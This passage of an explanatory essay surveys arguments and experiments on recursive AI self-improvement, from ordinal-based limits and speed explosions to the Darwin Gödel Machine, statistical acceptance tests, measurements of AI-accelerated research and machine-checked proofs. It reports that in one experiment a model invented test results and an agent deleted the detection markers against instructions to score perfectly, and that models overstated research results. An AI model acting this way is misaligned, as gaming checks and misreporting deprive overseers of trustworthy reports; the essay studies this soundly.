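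Alexander measures the agent's intelligence by the ordinals it can name. A program names an ordinal if all its outputs are programs that name ordinals, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. A program with no output names 0, and a program that outputs only that program names 1. A program that outputs a name for every natural number names ω. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a name for.

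Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and also knows that B is truthful. Alexander proves that A must have the higher intelligence:

1. Using B's code, A can write a program *N* that outputs every program B knows to be the name of an ordinal.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all these programs really do name ordinals.
3. A therefore knows that *N* names an ordinal too, namely the smallest one greater than all those B can name.
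4. This ordinal is B's intelligence. A's intelligence is greater than every ordinal A can name, so it is greater than B's.

A designer normally knows the code of what it builds and would presumably want its creation to believe only truths. If the designer knows that its creation does so, the creation ranks below it. If the creation designs another agent in the same way, that agent ranks lower still. These ranks are ordinals, and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends, so the chain must stop after finitely many generations, however high the first designer ranks. The same limit applies to proof-based agents that trust only weaker systems. Alexander concludes that his results are evidence against an intelligence explosion but do not entirely rule it out.

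But his measure leaves out speed and most of what people mean by intelligence. A designer that accepts set theory may rank above a machine that accepts only PA, but the machine could still prove theorems and design computers a million times faster, which would be enough for Good's argument.

The theorem also requires the designer to know that its creation is truthful, and good evidence is not enough. Suppose a designer accepts only PA but learns that mathematicians have used set theory for a century without finding a contradiction. The designer can build a machine that reasons in set theory, and if set theory's claims about ordinals are true, the machine ranks above its designer. The designer has good reason to trust the machine but cannot be certain of step 2.

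A chain of such designers can keep improving, but each generation adds to the risk that one of them is untruthful. If each of 1,000 generations independently had a 99.9% chance of being truthful, there would be about a 37% chance that all of them were. Alexander's theorem therefore limits improvement that requires certainty, but still allows improvement based on evidence. It does not cover current language models, because they sometimes state falsehoods.

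Alexander himself describes another exception, in which two agents each write part of a third agent's code and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the complete code, so the third agent could rank above both.

### Faster, or more intelligent?

In 2012 Hutter asked whether machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent. In a simple speed explosion, machines double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

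According to Hutter, the effect on intelligence depends on whether the agent, its environment, or both speed up. If both speed up equally, nothing changes from the agent's perspective. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can work out from limited information. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information but has less time to think about it.

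Speed alone could still have enormous effects. Hall estimated that human-level software running 1,000 times as fast as a person could read a book in a second and complete a college course in ten minutes. But it would have to wait as long as anyone else for the results of a clinical trial.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, no player could improve on perfect play, so even unlimited speed would not cause an intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it is so hard to compute that players can keep improving without reaching it. AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, and computable agents can only approach it. But scores on that measure depend heavily on the choice of universal machine, so we can infer little from the existence of a maximum about how much practical improvement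 is possible.

The choice of scale can also affect whether progress looks explosive. Suppose a chess program's skill *I* rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we use 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the score is 10 when *I* is 0.9, 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and infinite at perfect play. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, but noted that a tiny advantage can decide a competition.

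*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes a similar point about reliability. If a system's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. At perfect reliability this number is infinite, but the system may still be unable to do anything else.

Ord also examines how long each round of improvement takes, which models such as Solomonoff's 1985 equations leave out. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. If every round took a month and doubled a machine's capability, the machine would be 4,096 times as capable after a year, which is still finite. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, since some steps, such as designing new chipmaking equipment, can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate as AI takes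 over research, continue at a fast exponential rate once the rounds cannot get much shorter, and finally level off.

Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, but progress might level off much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. Gödel's and Solomonoff's theorems do not determine where any of these limits lie. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the maximum possible intelligence, but he could not rule it out.

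## Self-improvement by testing, and where proof is used

Existing self-improving systems built around language models adopt changes that do well in tests, without proving that the changes help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why they dropped Schmidhuber's proof requirement. Their system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, by having the agent edit its own code. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help the agent in one setup but confuse the model in another. The effect depends on the model's training and the task, and no known axioms describe these well enough for a proof.

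### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few working children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of programming problems with automatic checks.
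4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is an improvement before switching to it, because the new program may overwrite the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its old agents, so a bad rewrite wastes little more than the time spent on it. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the lineage that produced it.

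After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all of Polyglot, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain was smaller there, probably because the search had picked the agent that did best on the 50 tasks, and it did best partly by luck.

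Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made a large difference, and self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents write better changes, made a smaller one. When the first agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, and the difference on Polyglot was only five tasks.

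Some of the new features were useful with other models. The best agent could edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, and it made several attempts at a task and chose among them. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the first agent scored 19.0%. But on Polyglot, with the same model, the first agent scored 35.6% and the best agent only 36.8%.

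Only about half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. In a separate experiment, the language model sometimes invented test results instead of running the tests, and the researchers asked the system to stop this. They detected invented results using markers that the agent's code logged whenever it really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, but the model could still invent results.

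A proof requirement would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose utility function was the detector's score could have proved that removing the markers raises its utility. Requiring proof prevents mistakes about what will raise the score, but it does not correct a badly chosen score.

The language model never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every rewrite, and the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues hope that later agents will train new models, but they left this out because of the cost. Even without such training, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

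### Which agents have good descendants

The loop relies on the assumption that an agent with a high score will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

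Their system instead scores an agent by the pooled test results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but its family passes 32% of tests and B's passes 56%, so the system is more likely to build on B. This measure had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with the best later score, even though Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant.

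The new system scored only slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine but used less than half the processor time. Both started at 40% on the 60 tasks. The new system reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested the best agent from a longer run on 207 tasks that the search had never used. It solved 11 more than the first agent and one more than a leading human-designed agent with the same language model.

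Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine with access to the true long-term value of each agent's line could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. None of these assumptions holds for Schmidhuber's original design, so the theorem leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. The working system also has only a rough estimate of the long-term value.

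*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes further variants, including one that combines changes from different branches and another that evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. It also says that the original Gödel machine finds a globally optimal solution, but Schmidhuber's theorem does not guarantee this.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure told each agent what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. An improvement procedure that developed on robotics and paper-reviewing tasks also produced better agents for grading mathematical solutions. The language model and the tests remained fixed, and the researchers state that their results do not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

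*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that one unchanging program with access to the same model and tests could simulate such a system and all its edits to itself. Self-editing therefore cannot make an uncomputable problem computable, but it can make a slow or unreliable solution practical.

### What an error bound certifies

An agent can beat its parent on a few dozen tasks by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's target theorem with a statistical test. The system chooses a candidate before comparing it with the current version on freshly drawn tasks. It has a total error budget, for example 5%, of which the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. A candidate that is no better than the current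 version passes a test with probability at most that test's share, so the chance of ever adopting such a candidate is at most 5%.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a program that classifies images. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, the first candidate was right and the old version wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development. On fresh data the counts were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it.

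The certificate covers only the average score on tasks from a stated source, so a certified update may still fail disastrously on a rare task. The score also may not measure what the designers want. The certificate does not show whether adopting the candidate now is better than waiting for a better one, as a target theorem does. The system also must not be able to edit the tests, the fresh data or the record of its budget, or it could cheat as the agent that removed the markers did. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may replace its own proof searcher.

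Small improvements require a lot of evidence. In a simple version of the test, a gain of ten percentage points needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90% chance of being accepted at the first attempt, and a gain of one point needs about 240,000. Both numbers are well above the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The shrinking shares can also stop improvement. Suppose no test can gather enough evidence to make a good candidate more than 1,000 times as likely to pass as a worthless one. The chances of a worthless candidate passing add up to at most 5% over all the tests, so the expected number of improvements the system ever accepts is at most 1,000 × 5%, or 50. Agents that trust only weaker formal systems face a similar limit, but the statistical limit need not apply if later tests can gather more and more evidence.

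In practice, strict rules may accept almost no updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several acceptance rules on reading and programming tasks, with 30 rounds in each run. One version of Wu and colleagues' rule never accepted an update, and another accepted three across all runs. A greedy rule, which accepts any candidate with a higher score, was too lenient, and 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not improvements.

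Gao and colleagues' rule, TRUST, limits the share of bad updates among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting any. Only 2.78% of its accepted updates failed to improve the system. Its final gain averaged 24.84 percentage points, compared with about 23.6 for the greedy rule, so most of the greedy rule's bad updates did little lasting harm.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings in the experiments, it ensures that on average at most 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. Three updates that each lost nine points would not violate it. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing the same validation tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the exact limit from data.

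### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies also use their current models to develop the next ones. This is closer to Good's idea than rewriting the software around a fixed model, but its effect is hard to measure. In May 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

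METR had access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative because it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Even a doubled pace does not show whether Yudkowsky's factor *k* is above 1, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more.

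OpenAI estimates that, working unaided, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, November 2026). The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when OpenAI described its earlier progress in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

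For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Current models may therefore speed up research mainly by carrying out well-specified work, and less by finding new methods.

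This progress does not depend on a proof that the next model is better. Developers train the model, test it and compare the results, much as Legg forecast for very general predictors. They do not use proofs because they have no agreed statement to prove. Legg's theorem is not the obstacle, since they do not need to show that a model can learn every sequence up to some enormous complexity.

### What machines now prove

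AI systems have become very good at proving precise statements. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version for the proof checker Lean was ready one day after the models found the proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Both came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

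Lean is a formal system with a program that checks every step of a proof. A reader has to trust only Lean's axioms, its checker and the translation of the problem into Lean's language, not the model that wrote the proof. Löb's theorem limits trust in proofs that nobody has seen yet, so it is no obstacle to trusting these finished proofs.

The same approach works for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs for seL4,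 the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A property like this has an exact meaning because the rules of the programming language determine what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The statement "For every input up to this size, no instruction uses memory outside its permitted area" is therefore about calculations, much like the statement that a program never halts. The proof covers all the possible inputs, of which tests could cover only a tiny fraction.

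"This trained network is better than that one" has no such agreed meaning. A network is also a program, and a formal system can describe every multiplication it performs. But "better" depends on which questions people will ask and what counts as a good answer, and every attempt to make it precise has drawbacks:

- If it means more correct answers on 500 fixed tasks, running both networks settles the matter and a proof adds nothing.
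- If it means a higher average score on future tasks, the axioms have to state how likely each task is, and a proof from false axioms may approve the worse network.
- If it means a higher score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, nobody can compute the score, and the ranking depends on the choice of universal machine.

Proof could still justify some self-improvement. A company can state exactly that a faster routine for multiplying integer matrices returns the same results as the old one, and a model could try to prove it. This resembles Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine. Such a rewrite would reduce the computation a system needs but would not improve any particular answer.

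### Learning to predict like Solomonoff

Solomonoff's theory has influenced working systems through approximations. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues, replaces the list of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. Context tree weighting averages over the whole family efficiently and gives simpler models more weight. To plan, the agent simulates a sample of possible futures instead of comparing every policy.

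The agent started without knowing the rules of any game but learned to play tic-tac-toe and a very simple form of poker almost perfectly. In a version of Pac-Man where it could sense only part of the maze, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when they became vulnerable. The family of models also excludes many simple patterns, such as the digits of π, which a short program can compute.

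Neural networks can represent a much wider range of patterns. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks trained on the outputs of random programs for a universal machine. To predict such data well, a network has to infer from the start of each sequence what kind of program might have produced it. After training, it can do this for new sequences without further changes to its weights. With unlimited programs and perfect training, the result would be Solomonoff's predictor.

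We can measure how far a network's predictions are from the ideal on simple random sources, because context tree weighting gives the ideal predictions exactly. A large network's predictions nearly matched them. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the outputs of a universal machine. The length in bits of the program that printed a sequence gives only an upper limit on how many points *M* would lose on it.

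In practice, the training programs have limits on their length and running time, so the networks are not trained on patterns that take very long to compute. This may matter little, since Legg showed that a general predictor needs to be complex only to predict such patterns.

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) considers transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It suggests that the shortest program for the data usually has most of the weight, so using it alone is a reasonable approximation. But a program can account for most of the data's total probability and still give poor predictions. On the toy machine with five programs, the shortest program for 000 has 62% of the weight. It predicts another 0 with certainty, while the full average gives 0 a probability of 65%.

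*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how many of the ideal predictor's guarantees still hold for a trained network. Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers every computable source, but training reduces only the average loss over many sources. A network whose average loss is 0.001 points higher than the ideal predictor's could still lose about 1,000 points more on a source that supplies one training sequence in a million. A small training set may contain no sequence from that source.

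Designers can limit the damage by averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple predictor, such as context tree weighting. With equal starting weights, the average loses at most one point more than the simple predictor, whatever the network has learned.
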